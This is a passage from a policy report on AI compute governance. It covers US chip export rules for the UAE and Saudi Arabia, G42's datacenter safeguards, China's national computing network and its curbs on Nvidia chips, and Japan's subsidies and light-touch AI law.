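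A gap in the July rule probably explains the confusion. American rules divide advanced chips into a more powerful class, ".a", and a less powerful one, ".b". An analysis published by Mondaq found that BIS had changed the regulation only for .b chips. For .a chips, which matter most for AI, the exemption depended on a statement in the preamble about which license requirements BIS would enforce. The text of the regulation still applied the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement to them.

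The November rule repealed that worldwide requirement, so BIS had to write a separate one for .a chips going to the UAE, but little has changed in practice. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license for the UAE only where the July rule would have required it, and that BIS will presume in favor of approval. That presumption makes the April deadline less serious for G42. If its exemption lapses, G42 will probably still get chips, but it will have to apply for them, and BIS could attach conditions to each license.

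The remote-access control still applies to companies on the approved list, as Legal 500 points out, so even G42 and Microsoft need a license to rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies.

### Security inside G42's datacenters

Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) reports that American officials have long worried that China could obtain advanced chips through the Gulf. In response, G42 developed what it calls a regulated technology environment, with guidance from both governments. G42 says it screens and authorizes staff individually, restricts access to buildings and systems, logs activity continuously and keeps the regulated chips separate from other equipment. It bases these controls on a catalogue of security measures that the American government uses for its own computers.

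In February 2026 G42 announced another layer of checks that would verify where each chip is and who controls it, and show regulators how the chips were being used. G42 also intends to track workloads cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Circuit reported that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic growth, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

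G42 announced these measures as plans and gave few technical details. Checking location would help detect a chip moved to China. Counting tokens could show how heavily a cluster was working, but it wouldn't by itself show who really owned the company paying for the cluster or whether someone had copied a model's weights.

Some outside evidence on the existing controls comes from *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS researchers toured a G42 datacenter and found no evidence against G42 and Microsoft's claim that its security matched typical American commercial standards. But they doubted that commercial standards would be enough against a determined foreign intelligence service, whether in the UAE or the United States.

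The legal basis for these safeguards has weakened. G42 describes the environment as a way to meet the obligations in its export licenses, but since July it has been able to import chips without a license. The published list of approved companies does not require them to accept inspections or report on their customers. The two governments may have agreed on such duties privately, and the general ban on prohibited end uses still applies. Otherwise, G42's main reason to keep its promises is that it needs BIS's goodwill before April 2027.

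### Why Saudi Arabia got less

Saudi Arabia's AI program runs through Humain, a company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Humain received the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. If one GB300 counts as one B300, that is about 1.9 billion TPP, or nearly 160 times what a datacenter can now rent to Chinese companies without a license. The UAE has since moved ahead, while Saudi Arabia holds a license that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. Park warned that the license "may be ephemeral".

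The two arrangements differ mostly in security and convenience. Under the November rule, BIS will also presume approval for chips going to Saudi Arabia, so Humain's applications should receive about the same treatment as those of an unlisted Emirati company. But Humain cannot order chips without applying for a license. A developer planning a gigawatt of capacity over several years would prefer the Emirati arrangement, because a delayed license could leave an expensive building empty.

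Park offers several explanations for the gap. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, which is a closer relationship than Saudi Arabia has as a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, and it isn't clear that Humain has a comparable arrangement. The Emirati framework also came six months before the Saudi one. Ties to China explain less than one might expect, because both countries have them. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

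Critics suspect that an investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, also influenced the chip approvals. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of the business for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chair of both G42 and MGX, reportedly backed the purchase. Democratic lawmakers have questioned the link, and before the November 2026 midterm elections they promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. The White House denies any conflict of interest and says that the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage.

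No public evidence shows that the administration traded chips for the investment, and the UAE's military help is a plausible reason for favoring the country. Still, conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to prevent a foreign official from having an interest in both transactions. Suspicion of a trade could also make it easier for a later administration to withdraw privileges that it thinks its predecessor sold.

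### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia also wants to host other countries' data. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025. The draft would allow data embassies, which are datacenters, or parts of them, where a foreign country's law governs the data. It proposes three kinds:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data and systems under its own law, by agreement with Saudi Arabia.
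- In an extended hub, a company would run the datacenter under an agreement with the foreign government, whose law would again apply.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store its customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help to carry out that state's court orders.

Bahrain acted on a similar idea in 2018, with a decree that lets foreign customers of its cloud datacenters keep their data under their own country's law. G42 is now selling a version. AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*, a company press release, describes agreements between governments that decide which country's law applies, and software from Core42 that controls access to the data and keeps records for auditors.

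These arrangements could make the Gulf more attractive to governments that want AI services but cannot build large datacenters, but the United States would still control the hardware. Suppose France opened a private hub in Riyadh with Nvidia chips. French law would protect the data, but BIS would still decide whether the chips could be delivered and could object if the hub served a Chinese company. A hub with American chips would be close to useless for China, because the hub could have only a few hundred of them before its operator needed a license.

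The Gulf states might need data embassies of their own abroad. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a state running its own servers has nowhere obvious to move its work if they are destroyed, whereas a large cloud company can shift it to another country. Estonia solved this by keeping copies of its core databases in a datacenter in Luxembourg that local officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such a site yet. Marks thinks the hard part is persuading a host country to accept sensitive foreign systems that it can't inspect.

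### The smaller states and the rules on models

Qatar has less computing capacity, but it has money to invest. Its sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and in December 2025 its new AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Bahrain has hosted an Amazon cloud region since 2019. Oman has announced little on a comparable scale. All three are still subject to the American license requirement, with the same presumption of approval as Saudi Arabia, and none has a list of exempt buyers like the UAE's.

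The Gulf states ask very little of the companies that develop models there. By the end of 2025, none had a binding law aimed at advanced AI models or used a training-compute threshold. The UAE had a charter of AI principles, and Saudi Arabia had ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI, all voluntary. Oman had a national policy on safe and ethical use. Members of Bahrain's upper house had proposed an AI law, but it had not passed.

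Some binding rules affect AI indirectly. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman all have data protection laws. Dubai's main financial free zone regulates autonomous systems that process personal data, and Qatar's central bank has issued AI rules for the financial companies it licenses. None of these rules would require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

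The American conditions do not fill this gap, because they restrict who uses the chips but put few limits on what is built with them. If OpenAI trained a hazardous model at Stargate UAE, it would break no export rule as long as it kept the model away from prohibited users. It would presumably still have to file the reports that California law requires, since it is a Californian company. A local developer might not have to report to anyone. This case is realistic, because Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center, has for years developed its own Falcon models and published the weights.

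### War damage

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, attacks on two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE damaged two of the company's datacenter zones there. A zone is a group of datacenters with its own power and network connections, so a failure in one zone does not bring down the others. Customers who follow the usual advice keep copies in more than one zone. In September AWS said it could not restore data and resources that customers had held only in one of its Emirati zones.

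Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had struck an Amazon datacenter in Bahrain and accused the facility of helping American intelligence. If an opponent sees datacenters as part of the American war effort, closer ties with Washington make them more likely targets. G42's safeguards are designed to prevent theft and misuse, so they don't protect against missiles.

The damage has not stopped construction. EnterpriseAM, citing the property company JLL, reports that the Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of datacenter capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 gigawatts planned. Advanced security can add up to 5% to building costs, which is affordable for projects of this size. The greater worry is that a strike could destroy thousands of chips that would take months to replace. Park thinks it is legitimate to ask whether Washington should consider the risk of attack when it decides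 how many chip exports to allow.

### Autonomy or dependence

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf is gaining autonomy by making itself useful to American companies. They need its energy and its access to customers in Asia and Africa, so they would also suffer if Washington cut the region off. He describes a "lock-in effect" and doubts that even a Democratic Congress would reverse the policy. He also points to models with openly available weights, which Gulf companies can run without an American developer's permission.

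The dependence is mutual but very uneven. An American company that has spent billions on a datacenter in Abu Dhabi will lobby hard to keep it supplied, and the chips already there would keep working if BIS stopped new deliveries. But the United States has most of the world's AI compute and could manage without the Gulf's, while the Gulf has no other source of comparable chips. Nvidia's rivals AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, and buying from Huawei again would endanger the arrangement. Gulf states that use open models don't need an American company to supply the model, but they still need American chips to run it.

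Gulf investment in AI companies does not change the balance much either. MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and it has backed OpenAI and xAI. But Anthropic's October stock market filing listed no Gulf investor with a stake of 5%, the level that requires disclosure. Stakes below that level may earn a lot of money, but they give investors little say over where the company builds or whom it serves.

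On the three levels of compute sovereignty, the UAE has datacenters on its own soil, a domestic operator in G42, and American chips. The April deadline puts G42's status as a domestic operator at risk. If G42 became a U.S. company to keep its exemption, the UAE would have more compute than ever, but less of it would be under Emirati control.

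## How does China plan and control its compute?

China's government discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when the US government allows the sale. This is roughly the opposite of the choice made by the UAE's main AI company, which gave up Huawei to get American chips. China's government also steers new datacenters towards regions with cheap electricity and is linking them into a national network. Chinese companies have made up for scarce chips by renting Nvidia hardware abroad, which supplied about 30% of their AI compute before the American rule of November 2026.

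### Siting and linking datacenters

In February 2022 the government launched a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Demand for computing is concentrated on the crowded east coast, but land and electricity are cheaper in the west, so planners designated eight computing hubs and ten datacenter clusters across 14 provinces and regions. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), renewable power in Inner Mongolia, for example, costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, outside air can cool servers there for nearly ten months a year, and a signal takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing. By mid-2026, 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in the region.

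The program was more successful at getting datacenters built in the west than at attracting customers to them. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes idle datacenters struggling to sell their capacity. Regions had mostly built datacenters for their own use, with different standards, so a company in Shanghai could not easily use spare chips in Gansu. When President Xi Jinping visited Inner Mongolia in October 2026, he praised the industry's growth but warned against disorderly expansion.

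In a 2025 action plan, the Chinese government set a goal of connecting public computing resources nationwide, under common standards, by 2028. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, said at a June 2026 press conference that 145 trunk cables now served the country's datacenter hubs and that signals took less than 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs.

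That is fast enough for most chatbots, but splitting one training run between distant sites is much harder because the chips must keep exchanging results. In an article for the Communist Party journal Qiushi, translated in Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, network scientist Liu Yunjie reports that training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. If this works for the largest models, China could combine many modest datacenters instead of building an enormous one. Looking for a large site would then be a less reliable way for outsiders to find a large training run.

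The state can observe much more of this compute than it can direct. By July 2026 about 70% of the country's AI compute was connected to a national monitoring and scheduling platform, according to a Xinhua report on the network. But Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a trial platform that monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule work on only 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of national AI capacity at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second.)

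Local governments collect some of the data. In a 2026 notice, Shanghai's authorities invited compute suppliers to join the city's platform on condition that they report the type and scale of their capacity. This kind of inventory would be useful if China ever had to declare its compute under an international agreement, but it would not show what each customer was training.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

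In April 2026 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, placed computing among "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. On June 9 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a much more specific plan. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* summarizes it:

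- China would invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in datacenters over five years, or at least 5 trillion yuan including power infrastructure.
- State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the datacenters.
- At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers.
- Long-term government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money.
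- The datacenters would form a single network by 2028.

The government has not announced that it has adopted this plan, and by late November 2026 no official announcement had included the 2 trillion yuan or the 80% requirement. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people. According to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026), discussions were at an early stage and neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had confirmed the program. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the NDRC said that market forces would play the "decisive" role in building the network, which is hard to reconcile with state companies running most of it.

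The government has nevertheless made parts of the reported plan official policy, including the network and the preference for Chinese chips, but it has not published a quota. In September the industry ministry published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips and more work to make systems run on domestic ones, according to Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. The plan budgets 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, but that includes telecommunications networks, so the figure is not comparable to Bloomberg's. In October the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the construction of a national integrated computing network in their opinions on new productive forces. A November plan from three agencies promotes domestic high-end chips and software, according to Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*.

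Even the reported two trillion yuan over five years would be only about $59 billion a year, compared with the roughly $725 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. However, construction is cheaper in China, and the Chinese figure excludes private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

The industry ministry's target for capacity is also less ambitious than it looks. The ministry wants AI compute to rise from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). That requires growth of about 44% a year, whereas capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, to reach 2,185 exaflops. Chinese planners often set targets that they expect to beat. They may also doubt that chip supply can keep up. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the ministry, expects domestic AI servers to be in short supply throughout the period.

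### Measures against foreign chips

US export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but these companies have also bought few of the chips that Washington permits. Since August 2025, Chinese officials have discouraged or blocked many of those purchases, mostly without publishing any rule.

| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Officials urge companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 | Press reports |
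| November 2025 | State-funded datacenters must use domestic AI chips | Unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| November 2025 | Regulators bar ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new datacenters | Unnamed employees (The Information) |
| January 2026 | Companies may buy the H200 only in special circumstances | Unnamed sources (The Information) |
| May 2026 | Nine types of Chinese AI chip pass a government security review | Press report (Bloomberg) |
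| September 2026 | Industry ministry plan promotes adaptation to domestic chips | Published plan |
| November 2026 | Officials hold back about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Press report (Reuters) |

The November 2025 guidance was the most sweeping. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters' two sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationally or only in some provinces. Either way, it could affect much of the industry, because most Chinese datacenters have received some state funding. At least one project, in a northwestern province, stopped before construction began.

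The H200 was a harder choice for Chinese officials. After President Trump approved its sale in December 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 each. In early January, Chinese officials told companies to pause purchases while the government considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a share of Chinese chips as well. A week later, officials limited approvals to special circumstances, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They did not define "necessary" purchases, which would make the policy easy to relax if Chinese models fell too far behind. By June, the U.S. Commerce Department had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* reports that none had received a chip.

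The security review, by contrast, opens markets to Chinese products. Chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads were among those that passed, so companies can now sell them to sectors with strict data security requirements, where Nvidia is unlikely to compete.

Unpublished guidance lets Chinese officials vary it by company or drop it without admitting a change of policy. It would also be hard to negotiate over, because a foreign government cannot easily ask China to lift a ban on H200s that China has never announced.

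### Where Chinese companies get their compute

Public estimates describe shares of the Chinese market better than shipments. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, leaving at most 45% for domestic chips, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, although Huang returned as its chief executive on November 23, a few days after the new American rule took effect.

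Chinese companies can design competitive chips but have trouble making enough of them. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest products. Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips and, on some measures, rivals an Nvidia system with 72. This narrows the performance gap but uses more than five times as many chips, which are already scarce in China. At $8 million, the system is also too expensive for smaller developers.

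The gap is wider for training than for inference. In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly still regarded American chips as a stopgap, because domestic chips could run finished models but were poor at training large ones. China has since made progress. In August state television reported that the country's first cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips had begun operating in Zhengzhou, and in September Alibaba introduced the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. A large cluster shows that China can produce and connect many chips, but developers would also need to show that it can train a leading model reliably and at a reasonable cost.

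Chinese companies made up for much of their chip shortage by renting chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in foreign-owned datacenters in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the export controls. Chinese law bars companies from sending sensitive data abroad, so developers had to customize models for Chinese clients inside China, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*.

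Wang estimates that overseas datacenters supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute, while the Institute for Progress estimates 24%. The institute put the overseas compute available to these companies at about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Before the November rule, it expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, or about a third of their total compute.

These rentals made Beijing's restrictions easier to bear. A company that could not install Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia could use them in Johor, so China could reserve part of its home market for Huawei without forcing its best developers to train on Huawei's chips. The American rule blocks many of these rentals.

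### After the November rule

Chinese executives reacted within days to the US limits on renting chips abroad. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on November 18 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and could make a future version of the company's Hunyuan model take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that Alibaba might lower its long-term datacenter target. The company did not lack money or customers, since CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that quarterly revenue from its AI cloud and compute services had risen by 53%.

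Lenders and suppliers also became cautious. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that a Malaysian datacenter would have used to serve ByteDance. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects companies to compete for domestic compute, with Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed because they own datacenters. Startups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from those rivals.

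If the Institute for Progress's projection is right, the rule could leave Chinese companies with up to a third less compute at the end of 2027 than they would otherwise have had. The loss will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant licenses and Chinese companies can still rent small clusters abroad or larger ones in the United States.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Beijing gives several reasons for wanting its own compute. Liu argues that a shortage would hold back industry and even national defense, and that China cannot copy the West's approach while it lacks access to the best chips. He therefore considers independent control of the network a matter of "digital sovereignty". According to the People's Daily, Xi compared the pursuit of technological self-reliance to a new Long March during his October visit, a reference to the Communist retreat of the 1930s, and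 called the staff of a local computing center one of its armies.

The government is also counting on investment in the six networks and related areas to support growth and jobs, and it hopes to sell computing services abroad. The NDRC estimates that this investment will exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

Critics of the American controls argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers with no alternative, which is what the chipmakers need most. Those customers pay for the next generation of chips and help to fix the software. A scholar who advises the Chinese government made a similar point to The Straits Times, calling the restrictions a "window period" in which China could develop its own industry.

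The H200 case complicates this argument. When Washington relaxed its controls, Alibaba and ByteDance were ready to buy Nvidia chips in enormous numbers, but Beijing stopped them. American controls probably helped persuade Chinese leaders that they needed a domestic chip industry, but their policy of building one no longer depends on tight controls. Beijing's ability to refuse the chips also weakens the Trump administration's case that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

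Additional demand can't do much for Chinese chipmakers in the short run, either, because SMIC is near full capacity and more orders mainly mean longer waits. China needs more factories, and these need equipment that American and allied governments restrict. Beijing is trying to replace that equipment too. Reuters reported that companies building chip factories must show that at least half of their equipment is Chinese, and sales at Naura, the largest Chinese supplier, grew by 30% in the first half of 2025. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict equipment sales further. If it passes and they comply, self-reliance will become more urgent for China but harder to achieve.

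The evidence that controls slow Chinese AI is more direct. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned. Lau said the company wanted to buy GPUs but for a long time could not get them, according to the China Securities Journal. An executive has some reason to blame suppliers for low investment, but the waiting lists and the rush to rent abroad also suggest a shortage. China's AI compute still nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, but demand grew even faster. Chinese users and companies were processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March, more than 1,000 times as many as two years earlier.

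Both claims can be true, because one concerns AI development over the next few years and the other concerns the chip industry over a decade or so. The near-term slowdown is better supported, but China is responsible for part of it, not just Washington. Chinese officials held back 600,000 H200s, which would have added more than a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's total compute. Beijing seems willing to accept weaker AI now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later.

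### Rules on AI models

China has regulated public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2025, companies had registered 748 generative AI services, 446 of them that year.

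The assessment focuses on a model's answers. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a developer must check a sample of its training data for illegal material and prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When the model is tested on a random sample of 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The listed risks include political subversion, discrimination, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks.

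Since September 2025, labeling rules have required providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people and to embed hidden labels in the files' metadata. Online platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users when they find them.

Neither the 2023 measures nor the labeling rules contain a training-compute threshold. Under the measures, even a small chatbot must be registered if a company offers it to the public in mainland China. Companies have no duty to register models they use only internally, even one trained on 100,000 chips, or services they offer only abroad, where Chinese models have become popular. The October 2026 opinions call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. These could eventually lead to broader duties, but the opinions do not tie them to computing power.

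## How does Japan promote compute while regulating AI lightly?

Japan's government, like China's, wants its companies to depend less on foreign AI. But it is happy for them to use Nvidia's chips, and it asks much less of AI developers than Chinese regulators do. Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, has no penalties, though in November 2026 a government panel proposed adding some.

### Why Japan pays for compute

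Large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba. According to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*, these companies worry more about data flowing to foreign servers now that AI handles sensitive information, such as the condition of factories. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) thinks that relying solely on foreign AI puts Japanese industry at risk. A Cabinet Office discussion paper from April 2026 also mentions the "digital deficit", the amount by which Japan's payments for foreign digital services exceed what it earns from its own.

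In a December 2025 draft of its first AI Basic Plan, Japan's government warned that the country lagged others in AI development and investment and that the gap was growing every year, according to The Japan News' *Japanese Govt Plans to Double Staff Tasked with Checking AI Safety* (2025). Six months later, in a draft revision of the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office found that Japan had fallen further behind in both AI use and private investment.

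The revision set a goal of open "AI Sovereignty", which means avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company, especially in government, defense and critical infrastructure. This is a much easier goal than China's, because Japan can meet it by having several suppliers and being able to switch between them.

### Subsidies for compute and models

METI's support for compute began with cloud services, which the government listed as a critical product under its economic security law in 2022. The listing allowed METI to subsidize them. In April 2024 METI offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen for AI compute, most of it to Sakura Internet, a domestic cloud provider.

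The current program is much larger and also pays for a model. METI is committing up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years to a consortium led by SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group. The consortium gets 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on its progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026). SoftBank plans to spend another 2 trillion yen of its own on datacenters over six years (The Japan News, *Japanese Public, Private Sectors to Partner on ¥3 Tril. Project*, 2025). Two are under construction, in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, and in Sakai, near Osaka.

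The consortium's company, Noetra, has 44 investors, including Sony, NEC and Honda. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), it will first use computing capacity from providers based in Japan, then build its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which should begin operating in June 2028. That is just over a quarter as many chips as OpenAI's Texas datacenter had in December 2025. Rubin chips are newer and faster, but Noetra will still be well behind the largest American developers.

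Noetra may not need to catch up with them, because its main goal is "physical AI", meaning models that control robots and machinery. Japanese manufacturers have a lot of production data that isn't on the internet, and METI is helping pay to prepare it for training. This seems a more sensible use of 1 trillion yen than trying to surpass OpenAI's chatbot.

Japan's education ministry has a separate draft plan for the supercomputers shared by universities and national research institutes. It calls for increasing their AI compute at least tenfold by 2030, mainly by adding GPUs, according to The Japan News' *Japan Govt Aims for 10-Fold Increase in Computing Power of Supercomputers* (2026). A tenfold increase over five years would be growth of about 58% a year, a third of the recent growth rate of China's total AI compute.

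The known conditions on this money have little to do with AI model safety. Noetra must make progress to get its later payments. Cloud providers that receive economic security subsidies must submit a plan for keeping their service available and report on it every year. According to AllMind's *Japan to Allocate US$1.3 Billion to Spur Clean Power Demand*, a third program covers up to half the capital costs of companies, including datacenter operators, that use fully decarbonized electricity and benefit the region that generates it. METI may write security requirements into individual grants, but the AI Promotion Act does not require a subsidized developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities.

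### Power and siting

METI estimates that a datacenter takes one to two years to build, while a new power source takes one to 15 years, according to IT Masters Mag's *Dell, RHAELM y Jera idean modelo para centro de datos de AI*. Japan had not planned for rising electricity demand in more than a decade.

The government first tried to move datacenters closer to sources of power. Since 2023, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has promoted Hokkaido and the southern island of Kyushu as alternatives to Tokyo and Osaka, partly so that one earthquake could not disable most of the country's datacenter capacity. A newer scheme creates special areas for "green transformation" (GX), including a type for datacenter clusters. The Cabinet Secretariat's *GX戦略地域制度を通じたGX産業クラスターの創出* (2025) explains that clean power is unevenly distributed, so new demand should be located near the supply.

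On December 2, 2026, Industry Minister Ryosei Akazawa announced a broader datacenter policy. The government expects AI datacenters to need more than 10 gigawatts over the next five years, about six times what all Japanese datacenters use now. CNA reports that the government will create priority areas for datacenters and direct operators to sites where power is readily available, including the grounds of power plants and substations. It will also shorten environmental assessments for qualifying power plants. In its long-term power auctions, which are officially for "decarbonised" power, it will double the gas-fired capacity on offer, seeking up to 55 gigawatts over seven years.

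The details should come in a Power GX Strategy due later in December. As of December 5, the government had not published the strategy or settled the financing and regulatory changes. The 10-gigawatt figure is also rough, since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has told Akazawa to quantify the demand and the power needed to meet it.

Japan imports almost all of its gas, so the policy replaces some dependence on foreign clouds with dependence on foreign fuel. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a Tokyo law firm, writes in *Projects & Energy* (2026) that stable fuel supply has been the most pressing energy question since the situation in the Middle East worsened in February. But AI developers are in a hurry, and gas plants are a quick way to get a lot of steady power.

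Jera, Japan's largest power generator, will provide land for a datacenter beside its gas-fired power station in Chiba, near Tokyo, and supply the site with 400 megawatts for 15 to 25 years. RHAELM, a British developer, will build and run the datacenter, and Dell will supply the computing equipment. CNA's *JERA teams up with Dell, RHAELM on Japan's AI infrastructure* reports that the project will cost $15 billion and is expected to open in phases from 2028. The datacenter will draw power directly from the plant, so it will not have to wait for an ordinary grid connection.

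The Chiba datacenter would use almost a quarter as much power as all of Japan's datacenters do today, and Japan would need 25 of that size to reach 10 gigawatts. At Chiba's cost per megawatt, METI's 1 trillion yen would pay for only about 165 megawatts. Private investors will therefore have to finance most of Japan's compute, and many of them will be foreign. TechRadar's *‘The keyword is speed to power’* reports that Jera, Dell and Apollo, the American investment firm financing the Chiba site, may build 3 to 4 gigawatts within five years, some of it possibly elsewhere in Asia.

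Local opposition could slow datacenter construction in Japan, as it has in the United States. Residents have protested in Akishima, in western Tokyo, and in Inzai, in Chiba, and the town of Seika, near Kyoto, says it will not accept new datacenters. Tokyo's government plans to introduce a voluntary certification for datacenters that use renewable energy, meet efficiency standards and can supply power to their neighbors in a disaster, according to The Japan News' *Tokyo Metropolitan Govt to Set Up System for Certifying High-Quality Data Centers* (2025).

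### What the AI Promotion Act requires

In early 2024 the Japanese government seemed to prefer strong regulation of AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law that parliament passed in May 2025 instead aims to make Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*.

Most of the Act's 28 articles instruct the government. One Asia Lawyers (2026), a law firm, considers Article 7 the only one that really addresses companies. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), Article 7 states that companies that develop, provide or use AI are to "endeavor" to innovate with it and "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights,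 and then give companies guidance and advice.

The Act has no fines, licenses or training-compute threshold, and a company can release a model without testing or registering it. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, parliamentary debates indicated that the Act also covers foreign companies. This makes little difference, because they face no penalty for ignoring it.

Japan regulates AI mainly through voluntary guidelines, without fines or mandates (Clifford Chance, *Still no fines, still no mandates*, 2026). The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026) describes a revision under which companies should keep humans involved in decisions by AI agents, for example by getting a customer's consent before an agent sells them something expensive. In August 2026 a government panel broadly approved a code under which generative AI companies would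 either disclose their training data or explain publicly why they won't.

### The penalties proposed in November 2026

On November 27, 2026, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act. The government plans to consult the public and submit the bill to parliament in 2027. The table compares the current law with the outline, as Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) describes it.

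| | AI Promotion Act now | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk |
| Government requests for information | No penalty for refusing | Penalty for refusing a demand for a report |
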